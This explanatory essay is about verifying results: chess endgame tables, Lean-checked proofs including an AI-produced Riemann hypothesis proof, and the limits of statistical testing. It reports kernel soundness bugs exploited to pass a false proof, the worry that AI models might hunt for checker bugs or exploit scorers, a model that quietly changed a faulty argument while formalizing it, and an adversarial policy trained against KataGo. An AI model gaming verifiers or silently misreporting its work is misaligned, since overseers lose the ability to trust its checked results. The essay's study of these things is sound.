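In 2000, Ken Thompson and Peter Karrer found that White may need 262 moves to force mate with rook and knight against two knights. ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* (2002) notes that in most cases the slightest inaccuracy by White leads to an immediate draw. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through the moves and thought a grandmaster would understand them no better than someone who had learned chess the day before.

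A few years later, in *Rook handling* (2005), Krabbé described a 290-move win with seven pieces. He saw no progress for the first 260 or so, and then Black was suddenly lost.

A team at Moscow's Lomonosov University found the longest known mate with seven pieces, which takes 549 moves with queen and pawn against rook, bishop and knight. Krabbé picked out the positions after Black's 100th, 200th, 300th, 400th and 500th moves and asked whether it should at least be possible to put them in the right order. To him, all five looked equally far from a win, and Black's pieces seemed freer after 400 moves than after 200. Krabbé already knew the order, so this was only an impression, but the same task would make a good experiment with players who don't know the game. Five positions can go in 120 orders, so a player would be unlikely to find the right one by luck.

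ChessBase (2022) reports that the physicist Marc Bourzutschky went through the eight-piece endings without pawns and found a longest win of 584 moves. This figure counts moves to *conversion*, meaning mate or the first capture or promotion that leads to a simpler win. The comparable record for seven pieces is 517. Bourzutschky prefers this count because a few preliminary moves can inflate the distance to mate. In the 549-move win, for example, White promotes the pawn to a knight after six moves, and the difficult part begins only then.

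People can understand some of what the tables contain. Stiller calls the longest wins "fairly impenetrable", but he explains another discovery in ordinary chess terms. In that position White wins if Black has to move, but only draws if White has to move, because the two kings are racing towards the same corner and whoever moves first falls behind. Guy Haworth, who collects record endings, hoped that experts might one day explain the longest lines by similar principles, though Krabbé doubted it.

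### Endings that the experts had wrong

The tables also showed that experts had misjudged whole endings. Salvio wrote in 1634 that queen against two bishops is generally a draw, and Giovanni Lolli agreed in 1763. This opinion lasted until Thompson's computer analysis, published in 1986, found wins that take up to 71 moves.

The leading endgame expert John Roycroft wrote in 1972 that rook and bishop against two knights was "known to be a draw". Stiller's program found that White wins 96% of the positions with White to move. This figure somewhat overstates White's advantage, because White can often take a piece at once in a random position. Stiller still classes the ending as a general win, and White may need up to 223 moves to reach the first safe capture.

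Friedrich Amelung, who edited a chess column in Riga, had studied this ending in the early 1900s and thought the defence was hopeless. Max Euwe, a mathematician and chess champion, rejected his view in 1940. Neither could prove his case by analysing examples, because a few long lines cover only a tiny fraction of the billions of positions.

### The eight-piece tables

Each extra piece multiplies the number of positions to check by almost a hundred. *Op1*, from the free chess site Lichess, gives about 4.2 × 10^14 legal positions for seven pieces and 3.8 × 10^16 for eight. Lichess says that full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon". It offers a partial set by Bourzutschky, who sent the 63 TiB (about 69 terabytes) of data across the Atlantic on three hard drives.

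The set, called op1 for "opposing pair", covers positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn stand in each other's way on the same column. These make up 1.3% of the legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that players reach in games. Every game starts with eight such pairs, and one of them often survives.

The restriction also makes the set possible to compute. To solve an ending, a program needs the results of all the positions that captures and promotions lead to. Captures lead to seven-piece positions, which are already solved. The two opposing pawns can't promote unless a capture happens first, and if another pawn promotes, the pair remains, so the new position is also in op1.

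A single ending can depend on many others. To solve rook and three pawns against rook and pawn, a program must solve 175 eight-piece endings, because a pawn that reaches the last row can become a queen, rook, bishop or knight. If the program assumed that pawns always become queens, it would need to solve only eight, but some of its results would be wrong.

In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, Black could have drawn by moving a bishop into the corner. Analysts took about thirty years to establish that this was the only drawing move, and the op1 tables confirm it.

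### Mistakes in the tables

Checking every entry works only if the checker applies the rules and reads the data correctly. Hurd and Haworth, in *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations*, surveyed the errors people had found in endgame tables. Replaying the moves is a poor way to find such errors, since the correct moves look strange too.

Eugene Nalimov, who produced some of the most widely used tables, ran a separate check on each one. The check caught some faulty tables, but it shared 80% of its code with the program that generated them, so a mistake in the shared code could affect both. Hurd and Haworth add that nobody had found an error in the tables he released.

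A bug in another program, FEG, shows how such a mistake can spread. FEG treated two knights against a lone king as an ending that White never wins. White can't normally force mate, but Hurd's tables contain 240 positions in which the lone king is already in checkmate and 1,232 in which White can mate at once, out of about 11.5 million with White to move. FEG had failed to record the checkmates in endings where the longest win is a single move. The bug affected seven four-piece and 35 five-piece tables, and then many six-piece tables before Bourzutschky noticed it. A table that lists every position as a draw passes the one-move check except at the 240 checkmates, so a checker that also missed those checkmates would have approved it.

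Some tables are correct only for slightly different rules. Thompson warned that his table for queen and pawn against queen ignored promotions to anything but a queen, and Stiller later traced an apparent error to this. The tables in the survey also assumed that neither side could castle. This hardly matters in real games, where castling rights had never been known to last until move 49, but it does in composed puzzles. Hurd and Haworth give one in which White draws by castling on move seven.

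A correct table can also cause bad play if a program misinterprets its numbers. Some tables count the moves to mate, and others count only to the next capture or pawn move. Hurd and Haworth describe what happens when an engine treats the second kind as the first. Its queen can capture an undefended rook, so the table gives 1. After the capture, the count restarts at the number of moves needed to mate with the queen, which is higher. The engine therefore treats the capture as a delay to mate and gives one pointless check after another.

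Computers also make mistakes. Schaeffer's team found faults in processors, memory and disks. When they compared their checkers tables with an independent computation, they found errors in both. At the 2002 computer checkers championship, the program Kingsrow lost a game it could have drawn because it misread a correct database.

Hurd and Haworth think such errors are few and mostly temporary. They recommend a different remedy for each kind, such as file signatures against damaged data and labels that state what a table's numbers mean.

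### Tables with a proof

Their most thorough remedy is a table with a proof that its entries follow from the laws of chess. Hurd wrote those laws, leaving out pawns and castling, as about 60 definitions in formal logic. He then used a proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step, to derive the tables from them. In one definition, for example, a rook attacks squares in its own row or column. Readers can compare this with the official rulebook without knowing how to win any ending, but they have to watch for small omissions. If Hurd had not stated that all the pieces are on the board, his definitions would have described chess on an infinite board.

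The proof assistant also prevented the easy mistake of stopping the calculation too early. With queen and rook against a lone king, White never needs more than six moves to win, and the calculation finds no new wins for that ending after the sixth. But Black may be able to capture the queen, and White can need 16 moves to win with the rook alone. The calculation therefore has to continue to 16 moves before it can prove that six are always enough in the queen and rook ending.

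The computation took nearly 83 million logical steps and about five hours on an ordinary computer of the time. It covered every ending with up to four pieces and no pawns, about 800 million positions, and the results agreed with Nalimov's. But the op1 set has about 600,000 times as many positions. Hurd's method relies on compressing large sets of positions, which doesn't work well enough to go beyond four pieces.

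Hurd and Haworth thought it more promising to prove that the program which generates the tables is correct, though this was then too much work for a chess project. Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2025), in *Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms*, have since applied the idea to programs that search forward from a position and store results for reuse. They proved one common variant correct and found a case in which another violated their criterion for a justified result. Wesselink and colleagues say that testing alone often misses errors in these widely used algorithms.

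### When a correct table is not enough

We can know that a tablebase win is a win without understanding it, because the rules define winning exactly, the list of positions is complete, and a checker can test every entry. An explanation of why White wins would add no certainty. If it contradicted a properly checked table, the explanation would be wrong, as the experts were about rook and bishop against two knights.

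A forced win may still end in a draw in a tournament, because the fifty-move rule lets a player claim a draw after each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Stiller's longest win with rook and knight against two knights takes 243 moves to the first safe capture, so a defender who played perfectly could claim a draw long before then. The seven-piece tables on Lichess account for this rule. The op1 tables give the number of moves to conversion, which isn't always enough to determine whether the rule would prevent a win, so Lichess marks such cases as uncertain.

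The tables also give results only for perfect play by both sides. In a drawn position, they give every move that keeps the draw the same value. In a drawn ending of rook against bishop, for example, White can give away the rook without changing the result, because Black can't mate with only a king and a bishop. Against a human opponent, it makes sense to keep the rook and hope for a mistake. Human players also miss wins. Petrosian and Korchnoi drew a game in 1976 from a position that op1 shows to be winning for White. To choose the move with the best chance against a particular opponent, a player needs to know what mistakes that opponent is likely to make.

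Finally, a table covers only the positions in it. If each side in a six-piece ending had an extra pawn, the six-piece table would not include the new position, but a player who knew why White wins might be able to adapt the plan. Experts do learn from the tables, and the grandmaster John Nunn based instructional books on Thompson's. A game starts with 32 pieces, and the number of positions grows almost a hundredfold from seven pieces to eight, so checking every position will not solve chess as a whole.

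## Checking a certificate: machine-checked proofs

Many claims cover more cases than any computer could go through. "The product of two odd numbers is odd" covers infinitely many pairs, so no table could list them all, but a short proof covers every pair. An odd number has the form 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*. Multiplying 2*a* + 1 by 2*b* + 1 gives 4*ab* + 2*a* + 2*b* + 1, which equals 2(2*ab* + *a* + *b*) + 1 and is therefore odd. For 131 and 137, *a* is 65 and *b* is 68, and the formula gives 2 × 8,973 + 1 = 17,947, which is their product.

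A reader can check each step of this proof without knowing how anyone thought of it. A *formal proof* spells out every step down to the axioms and the basic rules of logic. It has so many steps that people normally leave the checking to software called a proof assistant (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while working at Microsoft, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its community library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that new proofs can use.

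### How the kernel checks a proof

Lean includes a lot of software that helps people find and write proofs. None of it has to be free of errors, because every finished proof must pass the *kernel*, a small program that checks each logical step.

In Lean, every statement is a *type*, meaning a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that kind. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Suppose *f* proves "for every *n*, if *n* is odd, then *n*² is odd", and *p* proves "131 is odd". Applying *f* to 131 and *p* then gives a proof that 131² is odd. To check this step, the kernel substitutes 131 for *n*, confirms that *p* proves exactly what *f* requires, and derives "131² is odd" as the statement proved. It checks the remaining steps in the same way, then checks that the statement proved by the whole proof matches the theorem. If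 any check fails, it rejects the proof.

The kernel doesn't search for a proof or assess whether the argument is sensible. Wegner describes a simple checker that goes through the proof once, in time proportional to its length. Lean's kernel can take longer because some steps require calculation.

People who rely on the theorem still have to trust the kernel, the axioms, the computer and their own reading of the statement, which together make up the *trusted base*. They don't have to trust the proof's author, so a proof by a language model requires no more trust than one by a professor.

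Until recently, formal proofs took too much work to be a routine check. Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years to formalize. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### Seventeen million lines without a paper

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For a complex number *s* with real part above 1, this function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, and mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to other values of *s*. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

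On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude. It also covers the Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19. He published it as Lean code with no readable paper. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, counts 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines. Two of the files state the five main theorems and derive them from results in the rest.

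Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the code has no comments and that Alpöge openly said he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Alpöge also said that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he called this number a joke three days later, and puts the real length at about 60,000 pages. Even at a page a minute for eight hours a day, which is too fast for number theory, reading it would take 125 days.

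Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog, Xena. It lists four questions to ask before trusting Lean code, especially code written by AI: is the statement right, does the code compile, does it prove that statement, and is the kernel sound? The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four and expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

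### Is the statement right?

People have to read the formal statement to check that it says what they meant, because the kernel can't check this. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a statement can be well formed and false.

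People would soon notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify. The theorem would then be true only because there are no cases to check, just as "every Black move loses" is true when Black is stalemated, and its proof would be very short.

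Alpöge's theorem uses the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib. Under that definition, the hypothesis is that if zeta of *s* is zero, *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Because *n* can be 0, the formula uses *n* + 1 to start the excluded zeros at −2. The definition also excludes 1 because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere. The true zeta function has no value at 1, so Mathlib has to assign one, and the exclusion stops that choice from affecting the hypothesis.

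Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this definition, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described the project behind it the year before. It is therefore very unlikely that anyone shaped the definition to suit the proof.

Robin's inequality provides a further check. It is a statement about whole numbers that mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. For every *n* above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of *n* must be less than about 1.781 × *n* × ln(ln *n*). The inequality fails at 5,040, where the sum is 19,344 and the limit is about 19,237, but holds at 10,080, where the sum is 39,312 and the limit is about 39,877. Maier reports that the new proof, combined with an earlier formalization, also gives a checked proof of Robin's inequality. People who distrust Mathlib's zeta function can therefore read a statement that doesn't mention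 it.

Lean code from other projects doesn't always state the theorem that people associate with it. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main result, but a reader who saw a paper next to a folder of checked code could easily have assumed that it did.

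Some statements are also too long to read comfortably. The start-up Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib, including those of the sporadic groups, which Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, because a wrong entry in a complete list would usually make the theorem false, and then no proof would exist. The proof is weaker evidence against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

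### Does the code compile?

Even compiling the code can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because unknown code could delete his files. The computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code compiled on that machine.

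For the Riemann proof, dozens of people reported a successful build within a day, and they all got the same exported proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He reports that all 175,187 files compiled without an error. He also confirmed that his copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, which rules out a doctored library.

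### Does it prove that statement?

A proof can end with a theorem called "Riemann hypothesis" and still prove something else. For example, an earlier file might change the meaning of a symbol or add a convenient axiom. Someone reading all 17 million lines would probably miss it.

The remedy is a program called comparator. Someone first writes a *challenge* file that states the theorems, leaves the proofs blank, and uses only Mathlib. Comparator then checks that the submitted theorems match these statements, including all the definitions they depend on. For the Riemann proof, the challenge and everything it depended on came to 51,692 definitions, theorems and other items. The statements matched in both comparator and a separate tool.

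Sutherland also listed the axioms that the five theorems depend on and found only Lean's three standard ones. They let mathematicians treat statements that imply each other as equal, pick an element from any non-empty collection, and treat equivalent objects as identical. Lean users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and any such gap would have appeared on the list as an extra axiom.

### When the paper and the code disagree

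A correct Lean proof doesn't show that a written proof of the same theorem is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrated this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with a faulty proof of a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The written proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, it quietly used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a proof that compiled.

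They found subtler differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof, as a paper and as Lean code, that a smooth flow under an outside force can *blow up*, meaning that the solution breaks down after a finite time. One lemma in the paper controls *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest theorem in the code needs *m* + 5. The code needs the extra derivative because it adds up terms that shrink like 1/*k*⁴, while the paper uses terms that shrink like 1/*k*³. For another estimate, the code proves a different bound by a substantially different argument.

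The final theorem is safe, because Lean accepted the whole chain of reasoning that leads to it. But the code doesn't support the stronger lemma in the paper, which another mathematician might want to cite. Bastounis and colleagues ask that written proofs go through normal peer review even when Lean code accompanies them, though they don't claim that the paper is wrong.

They also argue that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than deciding whether any given program will stop. This result covers all possible texts, so an expert can still compare one lemma with its Lean version, as they did themselves.

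The Riemann proof couldn't have this problem. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) points out that there was no written proof, so people had only the formal statement left to check.

### Is the kernel sound?

A kernel is *sound* if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in Lean. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Kumar's file had no gaps and Lean accepted it, but it exploited a bug that made Lean's kernel unsound, so it gave no evidence about whether the conjecture is true.

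Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that nanoda, an independently written checker, had also accepted the file. According to Lean's release notes (2026), nanoda did not have the same bug, but Kumar had exploited a different one in it at the same time. This limits how much reassurance several checkers can give. Two teams rarely make the same programming mistake, so an honest error in a proof is very unlikely to get past both checkers, but someone trying to cheat can search each checker separately for bugs.

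Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any theorem would follow, and reported it on 28 July. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* records that the developers released a fix an hour later. Less than a week earlier, they had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of an OpenAI model. That bug did not affect people who used comparator.

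In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, describes how its developers responded in the longer term by encouraging people to write more checkers. Thirty-six checkers now take part in a public comparison. AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and some people worried that a model given a hard theorem to prove might look for a bug instead. Breitner had seen no agent try this in Lean unless someone asked it to, though AI systems have exploited flaws in other kinds of scorer.

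Breitner considered the real solution to be *verified* checkers, which come with a formal proof that they can never accept a false theorem. He wrote one, con-leche, and the Lean community has another, con-ron. Both proofs assume that the usual axioms of set theory are consistent, as nearly all of modern mathematics does. They also address the concern that Lean's logic, and not just its software, might be flawed.

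Mario Carneiro had been working on another verified checker for years. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes the project, which proves facts about a Lean checker in Lean and also uncovered a soundness bug. Using Lean to verify a Lean checker looks circular, and a bug in Lean could in principle let a faulty proof of correctness through. But the proof would have to trigger that bug, and the checker would have to be flawed exactly where the proof was faulty, which is unlikely unless someone arranged it.

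The people checking the Riemann proof ran several kernels on a 62-gigabyte export of it, which contains only raw proof steps and no code that could interfere with the checker. According to Sutherland, nanoda took 28 minutes with 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes with 64. Another checker, lean4lean, stopped on five of the 175,187 files because they contained long calculations, but accepted them once Sutherland raised its limit. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron couldn't process one construction in the proof, so they neither accepted nor rejected it, but the joint statement lists both among the checkers that accepted it.

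The communities said they were fully confident shortly before all the tests had finished. Maier notes that Lean's own kernel was still checking the export on 22 November, though it had already accepted every file separately.

Three days later Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran the strictest comparator test on it. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all six kernels accepted it after five hours.

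By then, there was a stronger case for accepting the theorem than for accepting most long proofs that mathematicians have read. On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the generalized hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had used AI models to find problems in Masullo's proof, so there was much less reason to believe it, even though people could read it.

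### An older quarrel about four colours

Mathematicians argued about a similar case after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map. Kempe thought he had proved this in 1879, but his proof was wrong. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to nearly two thousand arrangements of regions and used a computer to check them, because the work was too long to do by hand.

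The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the four-colour theorem as proved meant changing the idea of proof. Mathematicians can normally go through all of a proof and see for themselves that it works. For part of this one, they had to rely on evidence that a machine had worked properly, much as a physicist relies on an instrument. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who come to accept whatever a genius called Simon tells them he has verified. He thought an appeal to a computer had the same form as "Simon says", although people may have better grounds for trusting the computer.

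Proof assistants have answered much of this objection. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005, so mathematicians no longer have to trust the original programs. They still have to trust the proof assistant's kernel, but that is a small general-purpose program that other people test constantly and can replace with their own, and Simon offers nothing comparable.

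The geometer William Thurston thought the controversy reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" more than doubts about the result (quoted in Avigad 2026, *Mathematical Understanding*). If he was right, better checking could not have ended it.

People have more reason to make this complaint about the Riemann proof than about Appel and Haken's. Appel and Haken planned their proof and left the cases to the machine. Alpöge set the general direction of the Riemann proof, but much of what nobody has read consists of ideas rather than cases. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

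### An empty triumph?

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede make a strong case against unreadable proofs in *After Math* (2026), their paper on the Navier–Stokes result. They distinguish a *logical* proof, which a machine can check, from an *intelligible* one, which people can understand, share and build on. The two used to go together because nobody could construct a very long logical proof without grasping its main ideas. AI can now supply a logical proof without an intelligible one, which they call an answer but not yet a solution.

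They write that an intelligible argument that doesn't establish its conclusion is at least as bad, because it can discourage others from working on a problem it hasn't settled. By this standard, Masullo's draft would not count as a solution either unless he can repair it.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, add that proofs are special because people can check them without trusting anyone else. But they accept that most mathematicians use many theorems without having checked the proofs. Anyone with a large enough computer can also repeat the Riemann check in minutes, which requires trusting software but not taking the word of Alpöge, Anthropic or the Lean community.

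Their argument about understanding is stronger, and Avigad gives a good example of what a proof can offer besides certainty. The numbers 5 and 13 are each the sum of two squares (2² + 1² and 3² + 2²), and so is their product, because 65 = 7² + 4². The same is true of any two numbers that are each the sum of two squares. One way to prove this is to multiply out (*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) and rearrange the result into (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)². Every step is school algebra, but the result looks like a lucky accident.

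The other proof uses complex numbers. The sum *a*² + *b*² is the squared size of *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The size of a product is the product of the sizes, so the theorem follows. Both proofs make the theorem equally certain, but a student who has seen only the algebra would have trouble guessing what else might be true. The idea in the complex-number proof leads to a large part of modern number theory.

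Fortune (2026) reports Buzzard's view that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain" so well that you could work out the result again from the idea. For example, he would know without a calculator that 131 times 137 is not four million, because two odd numbers can't have an even product. Nobody yet understands the Riemann proof this well, and checking all of its steps would not be enough. *Understanding in mathematics* (2024) quotes Bourbaki, a group of French mathematicians, who wrote in 1950 that a reader must also see why the author chose this chain of deductions over any other.

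But "empty" is too strong a word for what Alpöge released. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can now drop that assumption without knowing why the hypothesis is true. They can't do this for every result that relies on a "generalized Riemann hypothesis", because that name often covers broader families of functions than the Lean theorem does.

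The value of an answer on its own depends on the problem. In September 2026, shortly before OpenAI announced its result on the Navier–Stokes question, the mathematician Terence Tao discussed the question in a series of posts. Engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how well their fluid models work, so an answer would not change their methods much. The benefit was supposed to come from the mathematics people developed while trying to solve the problem. Tao worried that an AI-generated solution could spoil it as a source of further advances. The Riemann hypothesis was also a source of new mathematics, but many people needed the answer as well.

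### How well people have digested a proof

Understanding also comes in degrees. On the day of the Riemann announcement, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) listed three new results in order of how "digested" they were. Alpöge was an author of all three, with heavy use of AI. The Euler equations in the table describe frictionless fluids, and both fluid results concern flows with no outside force.

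| Result | Formal proof in Lean | What people could read |
|---|---|---|
| Blow-up for the Euler equations | Yes | A proof written for people |
| Blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations | Yes | A rough paper with a broadly clear strategy |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis | Yes | A four-page note and the code |

The middle column is the same in every row, so someone who only wants to know whether the theorems are true can treat them alike. The right-hand column matters to someone who wants to learn from them.

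People began trying to understand the Riemann proof at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three stages. The first uses deep results from number theory to put an upper limit on certain sums over primes. The second uses standard analysis to show that a zero with real part above 1/2 would break this limit. The third uses the fact that the relevant zeros come in mirror-image pairs about the line at 1/2, so if there are none to the right, there are none to the left. A mathematics student could follow the third stage and many specialists could follow the second, but almost all the difficulty is in the first.

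Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with the help of several AI models, shows how much remains to be explained. It reduces the key inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, but it relies on the Lean code for these and proves none of them outright. This is an unusual way to study a proof, but it is useful because readers know in advance that the argument works and can look for the reasons without worrying that they are wasting their time.

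Tao wants mathematicians to give such work more credit. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, he said they should care less about who proves a theorem first and more about finding its "right proof". Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, similarly suggests in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that universities reward new and compelling explanations much as they have rewarded proofs of open problems. Both suggestions assume that AI will leave the explaining to people. But Sernau's team used Claude to shorten the proof, and Rubinstein used it to write his guide, so AI may do much of that work too.

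In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates wonders whether the proof was mathematics' "Move 37" moment. The proof and AlphaGo's move both surprised experts, but only the proof came with a certificate that left almost no room for doubt.

Mathematicians can therefore use the theorem today, but the certificate covers only what the theorem states. It does not cover Dedekind zeta functions, for example, which play a similar role in larger number systems. Alpöge expects his method to work for them too. To find out, someone will have to understand the method well enough to adapt it, or ask an AI model for another proof and check that too.

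## Checking by trials: how many, against whom and at what cost

People judge drugs and cars by trying them and counting the failures, because no table can list every patient who might take a drug and nobody can write a formal proof that a car will get safely through traffic. The count is evidence about situations like those in the trials, and it gets stronger with more trials.

### How many clean trials it takes

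After *n* trials of a strategy without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the strategy fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, and each use is independent of the others, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who see a clean run usually rule out any *p* that would have given such a run less than a 5% chance. The highest value they can't rule out solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

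A bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A strategy that fails at that rate would fail about 100 times in a million uses. If the strategy fails once during the trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the testers need about 47,000 trials in total to restore the 1 in 10,000 bound.

The 5% risk of being fooled applies to each strategy, so more bad strategies are likely to pass when a computer proposes many. Suppose it proposes 1,000 strategies that each fail slightly more often than once in 10,000 uses. About 50 of them will get through 30,000 trials without a failure, by luck. Someone who sees only those 50 will think each has passed a demanding test. Testing each of the 50 in another 30,000 trials would leave only two or three.

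A match of a few games leaves a very wide range of plausible win rates. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in four games out of five, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 99.5% for its true chance of winning each game. With a 28% chance, it would still have won at least four games about one time in 40, and with a 99.5% chance, it would have lost at least one game about as often.

### Failures too rare to test for

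Some failures have to be far rarer than 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours for some safety-critical systems prompted their work on the subject. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to support such a claim. That would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the system, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once. Even 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century, and passengers would be exposed to the risk of failure during the test.

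Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also calculate what a failure-free record predicts. If the testers start with no reason to favour one failure rate over another, and then see *t* hours without a failure, the chance of another *s* failure-free hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, they can be 99% sure of the next ten but only 50% sure of the next 1,000. To be 50% sure of a billion failure-free hours, they would first have to test for a billion hours without a failure.

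Testers could try to get round this by combining two programs, each tested to a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, in a system that fails only if both do. If their failures were independent, the system would fail once in 100 million uses. But programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Suppose that 1% of inputs are difficult, and that each program independently fails on 1% of those and never on the others. Each program then fails once in 10,000 uses, but both fail together once in a million, a hundred times as often as if all their failures were independent. To learn the true figure, the testers would have to test the pair, so they would face the original problem again.

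Littlewood and Strigini concluded that other evidence, such as good engineering practice and experience with earlier systems, could strengthen the case somewhat but could not make up a gap of several orders of magnitude. Engineers have broadly accepted this. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate such extreme reliability that way.

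An aircraft program may well have no serious faults, and their argument does not show that the systems are unsafe. But in any affordable test, a program with no faults would almost certainly produce the same clean record as one that fails once every ten million hours.

### An opponent that looks for the losing line

All these calculations assume that the trials are a random sample of later uses. An opponent can deliberately break this assumption. KataGo, the Go program that experts use to judge AlphaGo's moves, had played many millions of games against itself, and enthusiasts and professionals had used it for years before anyone found a serious weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found one by training a second program solely to beat it.

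Their attacker could make only legal moves. It trained against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. A normal Go program's search uses the program's own network to predict the opponent's moves. The attacker's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. The researchers let the attacker run that network on any position but not use its internal weights.

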